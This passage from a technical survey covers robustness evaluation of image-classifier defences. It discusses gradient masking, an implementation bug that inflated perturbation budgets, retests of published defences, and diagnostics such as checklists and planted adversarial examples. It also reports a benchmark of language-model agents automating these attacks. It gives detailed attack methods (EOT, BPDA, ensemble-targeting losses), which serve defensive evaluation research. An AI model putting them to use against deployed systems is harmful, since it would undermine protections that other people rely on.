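Their plots show a spiky loss surface, which supports this diagnosis because both suspected causes would produce spikes. New noise at every evaluation changes the loss from one point to the next, and CrossMax switches between ensemble members whenever a different one becomes the median or the maximum.

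Tuning the attack lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a further 16 points, three times as much as EOT did. Such a large improvement shows that the attack had not converged before tuning, and the final version may not have either, so the last row is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Each figure in that row also has a standard error of about 3 points, because only 100 images were used, so the small difference between the datasets means little.

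### The bug in the first version

Zhang and colleagues first published their evaluation in November 2024 as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reporting robust accuracies of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. These figures were wrong because the attack had allowed perturbations of up to 160/255, 20 times the stated limit, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

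The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly limited the change to 8/255, but it measured that change from the image it had received. In the second round, this was the output of the first, not the original photograph. Writing x₀ for the original and xₙ for the image after n rounds:

- Intended limit: ‖xₙ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε
- Limit that the code enforced: ‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖∞ ≤ ε, which allows ‖xₙ − x₀‖∞ to reach nε

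A pixel value of 60 could therefore become 68 after one round, 76 after two and 220 after 20. When Fort ran the code, the largest changes after each of the first four rounds were 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 on the scale of 0 to 255. One of the images he published had a change of 83, which is easily visible. With a limit of 128, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same grey square, so no classifier could tell them apart.

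Fort discovered the problem when he wrote his own version of the attack, tracked the perturbation size and could not reproduce the published result. He then read the evaluators' code. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with his diagnosis on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged the mistake publicly two days later. Tramèr and his co-author Nicholas Carlini had both written well-known guides to testing defences, so even experienced evaluators can make this kind of error.

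A separate script should check the attack's results. It should load the original images from the dataset and the finished adversarial images from disk, and confirm that no pixel value differs by more than ε or falls outside the valid range. Then it should run the unmodified defence on the adversarial images and count the errors, repeating this several times if the defence is random. Because the script shares no code with the attack, it can't inherit the attack's error of using the wrong image as the original. Here the check would have failed at the second round.

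The correction raised the measured robust accuracy by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. The claim that the defence had almost no robustness left was therefore wrong, but the corrected results were still too low to support the robustness originally claimed for it.

### How much robustness is left

Fort argues that the evaluators tested a weak version of the defence, taken from a short public demonstration. Using a self-ensemble of all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for perturbations within 8/255. This model may well be better than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked. But the figure comes from Fort's own attack on his own defence, and unless the true value is well above 20%, it is also far below the 46.3% that AutoAttack gave for a single self-ensemble. Independent evaluators do not appear to have published an attack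 on the larger model.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zürich, Jabary (2025) used Fort and Lakshminarayanan's published code to build self-ensembles from the layers of a ResNet. The thesis concluded that the approach was promising, but that robustness without adversarial training remained out of reach.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. If a perturbation really turns a picture of the sea into a picture of a mountain, then "mountain" is a correct answer. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. The attacks had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one image and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other, and the audience mostly agreed with the new answers.

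That is a reasonable objection to the usual scoring rule, especially for tiny, blurry images. But two chosen examples don't show how often it happens, and a short list of answers makes agreement easier. To correct the robust accuracy, Fort would need people to label a random sample of successful attacks and their unaltered originals.

### Why recognisable perturbations were misleading

Another argument for the defence was that attacks on it produced recognisable pictures, whereas attacks on ordinary classifiers produce what looks like random noise. A pear acquired an edge that divided it into two apples, and the white of a cloud became snow on a mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations typically make sense to people will also be robust. Even *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* describes this evidence as perhaps more convincing than the defence's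 resistance to attack.

The pictures show only what one gradient attack found, so they don't establish that an attacker has to draw a mountain to make the model classify an image as one. If that were necessary, a small perturbation would not be enough. The pear and the cloud also come from attacks that allowed changes of up to 128/255, 16 times the standard limit.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments supply the best counterexample. They attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but wrote the perturbation as a sum of layers at many resolutions:

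P = P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄, with each Pᵣ an r × r image enlarged to full size

They optimised all the layers together and added random noise and shifts at each step. This produced recognisable pictures, even though the models had no special robustness. With CLIP, they added the techniques one at a time. A plain perturbation looked like noise, adding random shifts made the outlines of buildings visible, and adding the full set of resolutions produced a clear picture of Cambridge.

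So a recognisable picture can result from how the attacker searches. The defence puts the same three ingredients (noise, shifts and several resolutions) inside the model, where every gradient has to pass through them. They would steer a gradient attack towards smooth, picture-like changes even if noisier adversarial examples also existed. Zhang and colleagues showed that many successful perturbations exist within 8/255.

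### A better tool for attackers and image-makers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, but later work has mostly adopted their method of building perturbations. They had already used this method for transfer attacks on commercial chatbots. Using only open copies of CLIP, they altered a photograph of a turtle by up to 30/255 to resemble a cannon. GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus all described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle.

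Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, extended the method to generate images from models trained only to recognise them. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses it to study how a model represents text and images. Ordinary optimisation tends to find patterns that exploit the quirks of one model and transfer poorly to other models. Spreading the perturbation over several resolutions, from 8×8 upwards, makes the search more likely to find content that other models also recognise.

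## What is the record of defences that hide their gradients?

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly published defences that scored well against gradient attacks, only for later attacks to remove most of the score. Ensemble Everything Everywhere is one of the later examples. Hidden gradients explain many of these failures, but not all. Some of the original evaluations used attacks that stopped too early or contained coding errors, and at least one ensemble was broken by ordinary PGD on its members' averaged probabilities, the attack that mismatched gradients should defeat.

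### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a large number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At test time T is set back to 1, so the logits entering the second network's softmax are far larger than ordinary training would make them.

Suppose the temperature T is 100 and the network has learned a margin of 5 between its logits after they are divided by T. At test time, without the division, the margin is 500. This is far past the point where the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged. Changing the temperature doesn't alter any of the network's decisions, so it can't have removed any adversarial examples.

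Tramèr and colleagues note that an attacker can therefore break distillation by dividing the logits by a large constant. The substitute attack described earlier got round it without using the distilled network's gradients. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of how researchers test robustness, Talluri (2026) dates the start of the arms race between attacks and defences to Carlini and Wagner's demonstration that distillation fails.

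### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each. They searched for the smallest perturbation that succeeded instead of fixing a perturbation budget, so they reported average ℓ2 lengths, not robust accuracies.

| Combined defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
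|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and a generalist | handwritten digits | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if any two of the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Its designers reported 99.7% accuracy at telling attacked images from clean ones, but the attacker in that test did not know about the detector. Reducing the colour levels removes the gradient, so He and colleagues followed the gradients of the other two versions and checked each candidate against the full detector. The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had a lower average suspicion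 score than the originals, 0.168 against 0.225.

The second defence has one classifier for all ten digits and 20 specialists that each cover some of them. Its designers expected that no attacker could fool the generalist and every specialist at once. He et al. chose a wrong digit and based their attack on the sum of the losses of all the classifiers that could recognise it. After every attack, all of those classifiers chose that digit. This is an early case of a simple sum of losses being enough to defeat an ensemble whose members were deliberately made different.

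For the third, He and colleagues combined three independently designed detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attack treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and aimed for any other wrong class. Examples made against one detector fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. They suggest that this transfer is why combining the detectors helped so little. It may be part of the reason, but the attack targeted all three detectors together, so it didn't need transfer.

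Their conclusion that the combinations are not strong is fair, though combining did help somewhat. The perturbation needed grew by 23% over the best single part for squeezed digits, and by 81% and about 60% over no defence in the last two rows. The CIFAR-10 result for squeezing is odd. An image that passes the whole detector must nearly always fool the reduced-colour copy too, so passing the detector is the harder task, yet the attack on it found a shorter perturbation. This suggests that the attack on colour reduction alone missed shorter ones. All these lengths are upper limits on what an attacker needs.

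Only the colour reduction in this study really hides a gradient. The original tests failed mainly because they used attackers unaware of the defence.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

In a 2018 case study, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They judged that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set for attackers.

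Thermometer encoding, random pruning of neurons and random resizing were three of the six. A fourth, for ImageNet, altered the image before classification, for example by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy for the best versions and credited randomness hidden from the attacker. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA, which replaces steps that block the gradient with smooth approximations, and reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget in the original tests.

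PixelDefend, the fifth defence, moves an image towards one that a generative model considers more probable. Its designers dismissed an attack on the complete system because the gradient would have to pass through a very long computation. BPDA avoids passing the gradient through that computation, and it reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier from 46% to 9% at ε = 0.031. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

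The sixth fits the label less well. It is a detector that measures how far an image lies from its neighbours, and its designers said they did not intend it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues never had to attack the detector, because it missed high-confidence adversarial examples they had made on the classifier alone, so we learn little about gradients from its failure.

Defense-GAN partly succeeded, although the theory behind it is wrong. It assumes that the images its generative network can produce are safe, so it searches for the one nearest to each input. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among those images. A perfect search would leave these examples unchanged, but the real search is imperfect and disturbs them, which protected the defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore had to fall back on BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

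Both defences that held up used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Cascade adversarial training, which adds examples made on an earlier model, kept 15% at ε = 0.015, close to the 16% claimed for it. This was a weak defence, since ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at that smaller budget, but its designers had tested it with a strong attack before publishing and reported the result honestly.

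### Three ensembles in 2020

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a defence tested it against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence, whereas almost none did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 of these defences from three leading conferences, including three ensembles, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

The first was ADP, with its reported 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues used the designers' own trained model and strengthened the attack one change at a time:

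| Attack, with each change added to the last | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A boundary-following attack on the images left | 5% |
| The same, repeated | 0% |

The boundary-following attack starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It can make progress where PGD, which starts near the original, gets stuck.

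Larger steps, more steps and repeats removed 41 of the 48 points, so most of the apparent robustness came from a poor search. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's training loss that would encourage gradient masking, and Yu and colleagues later got almost the same result, 6.0%, with 500 steps of PGD. Misleading gradients may explain the last 7 points, and perhaps part of why PGD needed 250 steps.

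Two odd results in the original paper had prompted the suspicion. At ε = 0.02, ADP scored 30.4% against 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model, a result the paper does not discuss. An attack that started at the original image also did better than PGD from a random start, although the two are otherwise the same.

The second is the ensemble based on error-correcting codes, which compares its members' yes-or-no answers with a code for each class. If "cat" is 0110 and "dog" is 1010, an attacker who wants a cat classified as "dog" has to change the first two members' answers but not the other two. With more members, the codes can differ in more places.

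The problem was the unstable sigmoid and logarithms that combined the ensemble members. Removing them and switching to a margin loss reduced robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack also targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and kept any successful adversarial example it found along the way.

The designers had plotted accuracy against perturbation budget and taken the falling curve as evidence that the ensemble did not mask gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. At that budget an attacker can make all the images identical, so no classifier can score above 10% on ten equally common classes. Any accuracy beyond that could only come from a failing attack.

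The third was EMPIR. Of its three voting networks, one has full precision, one has 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one has 2 bits for both. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD, and their code already included a substitute gradient for the rounding. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031 with only 100 steps of PGD on the averaged probabilities. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.031 is also allowed at ε = 0.1, so the true accuracy at the larger budget cannot be higher than 1.5%.

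This result is evidence against the idea that joint gradients are the main obstacle in attacks on ensembles. EMPIR's members differed in kind and were combined by a vote, and Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used a loss that was wrong for a vote. They tried it first because it was simple, and they did not need a better one. However, EMPIR's members were not trained to make their gradients disagree, so its failure is weaker evidence about ensembles such as GAL, whose members were. PGD on the joint loss barely changed GAL's score, but MORA then roughly halved it.

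Another of the ten defences had the same problem as distillation. It trains a network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class, and the image gets the label of the nearest point. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, much as in a distilled network. Dividing the logits by a constant, the standard fix for saturation, lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then ignored the logits and moved the image's features directly towards each wrong class's target point, which lowered accuracy to under 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

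### Diffusion-based purification

The largest recent dispute concerns defences that clean the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into pictures in many small steps. DiffPure, the best known, adds noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to mask the adversarial perturbation, and the diffusion model is meant to restore a natural image.

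An attacker has to differentiate through the whole cleaning process, and storing every step takes too much memory. DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient with little memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) pointed out that the accuracy of this gradient depends on the numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed AutoAttack's failures to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness, and computed the gradient in segments. *ADBM* (2024) described the adjoint attack as a known flaw, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients and found DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, weaker than first claimed.

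Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in the supposedly exact methods. These methods save memory by storing a few intermediate images and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Some recomputed the steps at slightly different times from the originals because of a rounding difference. Most averaged too few random draws, so their gradients were noisy.

The worst fault was in the evaluation of defences that use the input as guidance. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the result. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and MimicDiffusion scored 92.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

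Kassis and colleagues also changed how they scored the defences, which should be considered separately from their other change. DiffPure draws fresh noise for each image, and earlier tests cleaned the finished adversarial image once. Kassis and colleagues cleaned it several times and reported two figures that look stricter: the share of images the classifier got right every time, and the share it got right by majority vote.

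| Defence (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Scoring | Earlier score | With corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | one cleaning | 62.1% | 48.1% |
| GDMP | one cleaning | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| DiffPure | right in all of ten | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| GDMP | right in all of ten | 31.1% | 7.0% |

The first row is the best evidence that bad gradients had inflated the score, because the scoring stayed the same and the corrected attack ran for only ten steps. The score fell by 14 points but did not collapse. GDMP's 5-point difference is within the noise, since the tests used 256 images. In the last two rows, the earlier scores come from PGD and the corrected ones from AutoAttack, so part of those gaps may reflect the choice of attack.

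Scoring by "right in all of ten" is reasonable if an attacker can submit an image repeatedly, but it makes any random defence look weak. MimicDiffusion's corrected score on this measure, with 128 cleanings, was 2.7%, but even a 1% failure rate per cleaning would make 72% of images count as broken by that standard. The majority vote gives a fairer figure, 25.8%. It implies that at least half the cleanings failed on about 74% of the images, so a user who cleaned each image once would have had an accuracy of 63% at most. The claimed 92.7% was far too high on any scoring. (Kassis and colleagues also drove majority-vote accuracy to nearly zero with a different attack, but it limits perceived similarity and not ε, so the result doesn't belong beside the others.)

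Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over many cleanings misleads the attack, because only some cleanings are vulnerable. Their attack concentrates on those. The same argument supports treating an ensemble's members separately. Kassis and colleagues found errors in Wang and colleagues' gradient code, corrected them and compared the methods again. Under majority voting, the selective attack beat the ordinary average by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure (38.3% against 39.5%, where lower means a stronger attack) and did clearly worse on GDMP (25.4% against 16.8%).

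The average gradient seems to have worked well enough for attacking a majority vote once the software computed it correctly. Kassis and colleagues also claim that the selective attack has no advantage, which is less certain. On the "all of ten" measure, DiffPure scored 10.2% under the selective attack and 17.2% under the ordinary one, a difference of 18 images. This is also the measure on which an attack should benefit from concentrating on a few vulnerable cleanings.

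### Automated attacks

Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Two of them later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how far language models can automate such attacks. An agent receives the code of a published defence, 1,000 images and a budget, and must produce adversarial examples. The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the adversarial examples is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

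The best agent on the real defences in that first version, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. The agent worked in four stages, which shows where it lost the others:

| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent can run the defence on an image | 31 |
| It has a differentiable version | 22 |
| One gradient step produces adversarial examples | 13 |
| Repeated steps break the defence | 11 |

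Twenty defences survived because the agent couldn't get them running in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. For nine more, the agent had a gradient that was useless for finding adversarial examples. In one of these cases, the agent had made up a derivative that returned the sum of the pixels. When a defence obfuscated its gradients so that repeated steps made no progress, the agent never found the right fix.

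In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that all their agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Much more capable coding agents have since appeared, so these scores are a lower bound on what automated attacks can do now. The benchmark can't establish that an unbroken defence is robust. Some of its implementations are simplified or have poor settings, so a successful attack doesn't conclusively refute a defence either.

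### How representative the failures are

The table lists the cases where the earlier and later scores are reasonably comparable. All are for CIFAR-10 except random resizing, and all budgets are in ℓ∞. The earlier score for DiffPure comes from a previous retest, and the one for Ensemble Everything Everywhere comes from AutoAttack.

| Retest | Defence | ε | Earlier score | Later score | Main reason for the gap |
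|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 50% | 0% | jumps block the gradient |
| 2018 | PixelDefend | 0.031 | 46% | 9% | no attack on the full system |
| 2018 | Random resizing (ImageNet) | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | attack fitted fixed resizings |
| 2018 | Cascade adversarial training | 0.015 | 16% | 15% | no real gap |
| 2020 | ADP | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | search stopped too early |
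| 2020 | Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | unstable arithmetic |
| 2020 | EMPIR | 0.1, then 0.031 | 13.5% | 1.5% | unclear |
| 2020 | k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | jumps mislead the gradient |
| 2022 | GAL, eight members | 0.01 | 56.3% | 27.4% | attack followed a joint loss |
| 2024 | Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 8/255 | 61.8% | 11.3% | noise and the combination rule |
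| 2024–25 | DiffPure | 8/255 | 62.1% | 48.1% | errors in the attack's gradient |
| 2024–25 | MimicDiffusion | 8/255 | 92.7% | 25.8% (majority vote) | missing part of the gradient |

This list doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because people who retest defences look for ones that seem too good and tend to publish only when they succeed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues remark that the field hardly regards breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers collect eight or ten breaks at a time. These researchers count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later work has shown to be ineffective. Their own search found 1,652 papers that may propose a defence. They selected 211 as distinct defences with public code but could get only 46 to run, and nobody knows how most of the others would fare.

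Two samples suffer less from this selection bias. The ICLR 2018 study took every eligible paper, and seven of nine defences failed. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's original test covered more than 50 models and gave a lower score than the published one in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Published scores are therefore usually too high even when nobody picked the targets for looking suspicious. But most of these defences did not fail completely, and a lower score doesn't show that a defence hid its gradients. The sample used by Tramèr and colleagues falls somewhere in between. They chose their 13 defences for variety, preferred the ensembles that looked strongest, and reported every defence they picked, so their 13 out of 13 successes are not the result of leaving out failed attacks.

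Talluri's review adds little to the estimate, since it covers only nine sources and most of them are about faulty evaluation. It does report that TRADES, a standard variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and loss weights. The two defences that survived in 2018 show that adversarial training can pass a retest, but using it doesn't guarantee that a defence will.

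The choice of which defences to retest affects the overall failure rate, but if a defence misclassifies an image within the perturbation budget, the attack has succeeded regardless of why that defence was chosen. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all 13 defences, and all but one group, which never replied, accepted that the attacks worked. The remaining risk is a faulty retest, since bugs can raise or lower the score. A wrong gradient made MimicDiffusion look almost invulnerable, while a wrong limit on the perturbation made Ensemble Everything Everywhere look worthless for a few weeks in 2024.

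## How can an evaluator tell hidden gradients from real robustness?

When an attack fails, the evaluator needs to know whether the attack was capable of succeeding. They can look for results that a working attack could not produce, or run the attack on a model known to have adversarial examples and see whether it finds them. Both checks can show that a robustness score is unreliable, but passing them does not prove that the score is right.

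### Warning signs

| Result | Why it suggests that the attack is failing |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could have taken the same step and stopped, so it must have got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses | Random points rarely hit a small target, so adversarial examples must be common and the gradient must lead away from them |
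| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the perturbation | The attacker could replace the image with a photograph of something else |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | The larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one did, and many more |
| Accuracy keeps falling with more steps or restarts | The search had not finished when the evaluator stopped it |

The last row is a general check on whether a search has converged. The others come from Athalye and colleagues, who suggested sampling at least 100,000 random points and warned that their list might not cover every case.

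*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports most of these checks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the accuracy of four of those networks at ε = 8/255, with one column for PGD at twice that budget. SPSA is the gradient-free attack that estimates slopes from pairs of loss values.

| Training | No attack | Single step | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
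| On PGD examples | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| On single-step examples | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The network trained on single-step examples clearly masks its gradients. The single-step attack raised its accuracy from 71% to 77%, and to 88.5% at twice the budget, although PGD succeeded on every image. Comparing single-step and iterative attacks does not reveal the masking here, because PGD did far better than the single-step attack. Gomes therefore also treats any large gap between a single-step attack and stronger ones as a warning sign.

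Feature Scatter, a published defence, is harder to identify as hiding its gradients. PGD beat the single-step attack, SPSA beat PGD by only half a percentage point, and PGD with no limit on the perturbation reduced accuracy to 0%. The only clear warning sign was that doubling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy by just 6 points, compared with 21.5 for the network trained on PGD examples. Adversarial Interpolation showed a similar sign, and it also kept 4% accuracy with no limit on the perturbation.

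A warning sign is strong evidence that an attack is failing, but its absence is weak evidence that the attack works. For example, on the ensemble that picks one of two members at random, PGD stopped at (−0.71, −0.71) and fooled neither. A single step, longer runs and restarts all end at the same point, so none of these checks exposes the failure. Random sampling would, because about 4% of the points within the budget fool one of the members, but only because the image has two pixels. With the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to both gradients, so random sampling would almost never succeed.

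### A defence that passes the checklist

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) lists eight papers that used the five signs as a test for hidden gradients. Its counterexample to the test is parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or activations each time the network runs. Adversarial training sets the amount of noise.

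They trained a ResNet-50 with and without this noise on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255. Under PGD, the noise appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the figure fell to 44.5%, six points below the network without noise. All 16 noisy networks they tested, including six vision transformers, looked more robust than their plain counterparts under ordinary PGD but less robust once the attack averaged over the noise.

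PNI's noise probably weakened PGD without stopping it. Extra steps and larger budgets would still have helped the attack, so none of the comparisons would have looked wrong. The claim that PNI passes the checklist comes from tests by PNI's designers. Popovic and colleagues cite those tests but did not repeat them.

They recommend adding expectation over transformation (EOT) to the checklist, but acknowledge that the longer list could still miss cases. EOT would not help with an ensemble that always runs all its members, since there is no randomness to average over.

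### Measuring masking by degree

PNI's weakness was partly hidden, and a yes-or-no checklist can't record that. Gomes tried five measures of how misleading a network's gradients are, and two worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that a single-step attack and PGD produce for the same image. The other is the average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at successive steps. Both are low when PGD has to keep changing direction.

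On the first measure at ε = 8/255, the network trained on PGD examples scored 0.72 and the one trained on single-step examples scored 0.07. Feature Scatter scored 0.48 and Adversarial Interpolation 0.45, while the nine other published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The measure therefore identified the two suspicious defences without a stronger attack.

PGD fooled three undefended networks on every image, even though they scored only 0.06, 0.07 and 0.29. A low score shows that the gradient at the original image poorly predicts where PGD ends up, but PGD may still succeed. Gomes points out that scores also depend on the architecture, so an evaluator first needs a score from a robust network of the same design to compare against.

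A high score can also mislead, because the measure uses PGD's result as the reference. In the two-member example, the single step and PGD produce the same perturbation, so the ensemble scores a perfect 1 even though PGD overstates its robust accuracy by 50 points. These measures can detect gradients that change direction, but not a loss that peaks in the wrong place.

Other diagnostics monitor the attack while it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators, each linked to a fix, and tests them on more than 15 models. The indicators can catch problems such as vanishing gradients, but only in attacks that use gradients.

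### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, borrow an idea from software engineering, the unit test, which checks a piece of code on a case with a known answer. They alter the defended model so that it must have an adversarial example, then run the original attack on it. For each image, the evaluator does the following:

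1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more at exactly distance ε from the image.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the image and the inner points in one class and the outer points in another. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack the new model, starting from the image.

Every outer point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none has failed. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones. Without this step, the test could miss an attack that fails because the original logits are too large.

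The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The evaluator compares this score with the success rate of random sampling that tries about as many points as the attack made queries. If random sampling does well, the test is too easy, and the evaluator can make it harder by adding inner points or moving the new boundary closer to the outer points.

An attack that scores 0.60 misses four out of ten adversarial examples that are known to exist. If random sampling scores 0.05, the attack is still getting useful information from the model, but if random sampling scores 0.55, the attack is hardly better than chance.

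If the score is low, the evaluator should repair the attack and run it again rather than use the score to correct the robust accuracy. Suppose the original model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and 50% under attack, so the attack fooled it on 40 images in 100. With a score of 60%, the correction would treat those 40 as 60% of the vulnerable images, which gives about 67 vulnerable images and a robust accuracy of 23%. This assumes that planted and natural adversarial examples are equally hard to find, and there is no reason to expect that.

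Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to a defence that reported 60.15% robust accuracy. The attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04. They found that the evaluation code had not frozen the network's batch-normalisation statistics, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

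The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Feature Scatter's evaluation passed wrongly because random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of images and the test could not be made harder. The other wrong pass came from an attack that pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. On images that the model already got wrong, this sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this error because its altered model classifies every starting image correctly.

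Stronger attacks eventually broke all 13 defences, and four of those attacks also failed the test. An attack that fails the test can therefore still find valid adversarial examples, but the failure suggests that there are more. Because none of the 13 defences was robust, the study doesn't show how the test behaves on a robust defence.

The test needs changes for ensembles. For the ensemble based on error-correcting codes, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a matching set of two-class outputs. If the members are separate networks, an evaluator could replace each member's last layer and keep the combination rule. But a planted point that fools every member may be an easy target for a joint loss. A harder test would plant points that fool only as many members as the combination rule requires.

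### Checks for ensembles

An evaluator can attack each member alone and try the resulting images on the whole ensemble. A joint attack should do at least as well as these single-member attacks. If it doesn't, the joint loss is a poor guide for the attack. When the ensemble picks a member at random, the evaluator can also use the members' separate scores to check whether its reported accuracy is possible, as with boosted adversarial training.

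An evaluator can also save every attacked image and score it under every combination rule. This takes almost no extra computation, because the members' outputs don't depend on the rule. Different scores may only mean that some rules are more robust than others. But if images made against the averaged logits fool the vote more often than images made against the vote itself, the attack on the vote is failing. A transfer test of this kind gave the clearest evidence against CrossMax.

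The third check is to compare PGD on the joint loss with an attack that weights members separately, such as MORA, using the same number of steps for both. With eight members trained by GAL, the results differed by 25 points at 500 steps. A small difference is less informative, since both attacks might have the same fault.

Finally, the evaluator can count how many members each attacked image fools and plot the ensemble's accuracy against that number. Suppose an attack on three members fails on 60 images. If it fooled no member on most of those images, but separate attacks easily fool each member, the attack is probably stuck between conflicting gradients. If it fooled two members but the third outweighed them, the next attack should concentrate on the third.

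### Comparing an attack with exact search

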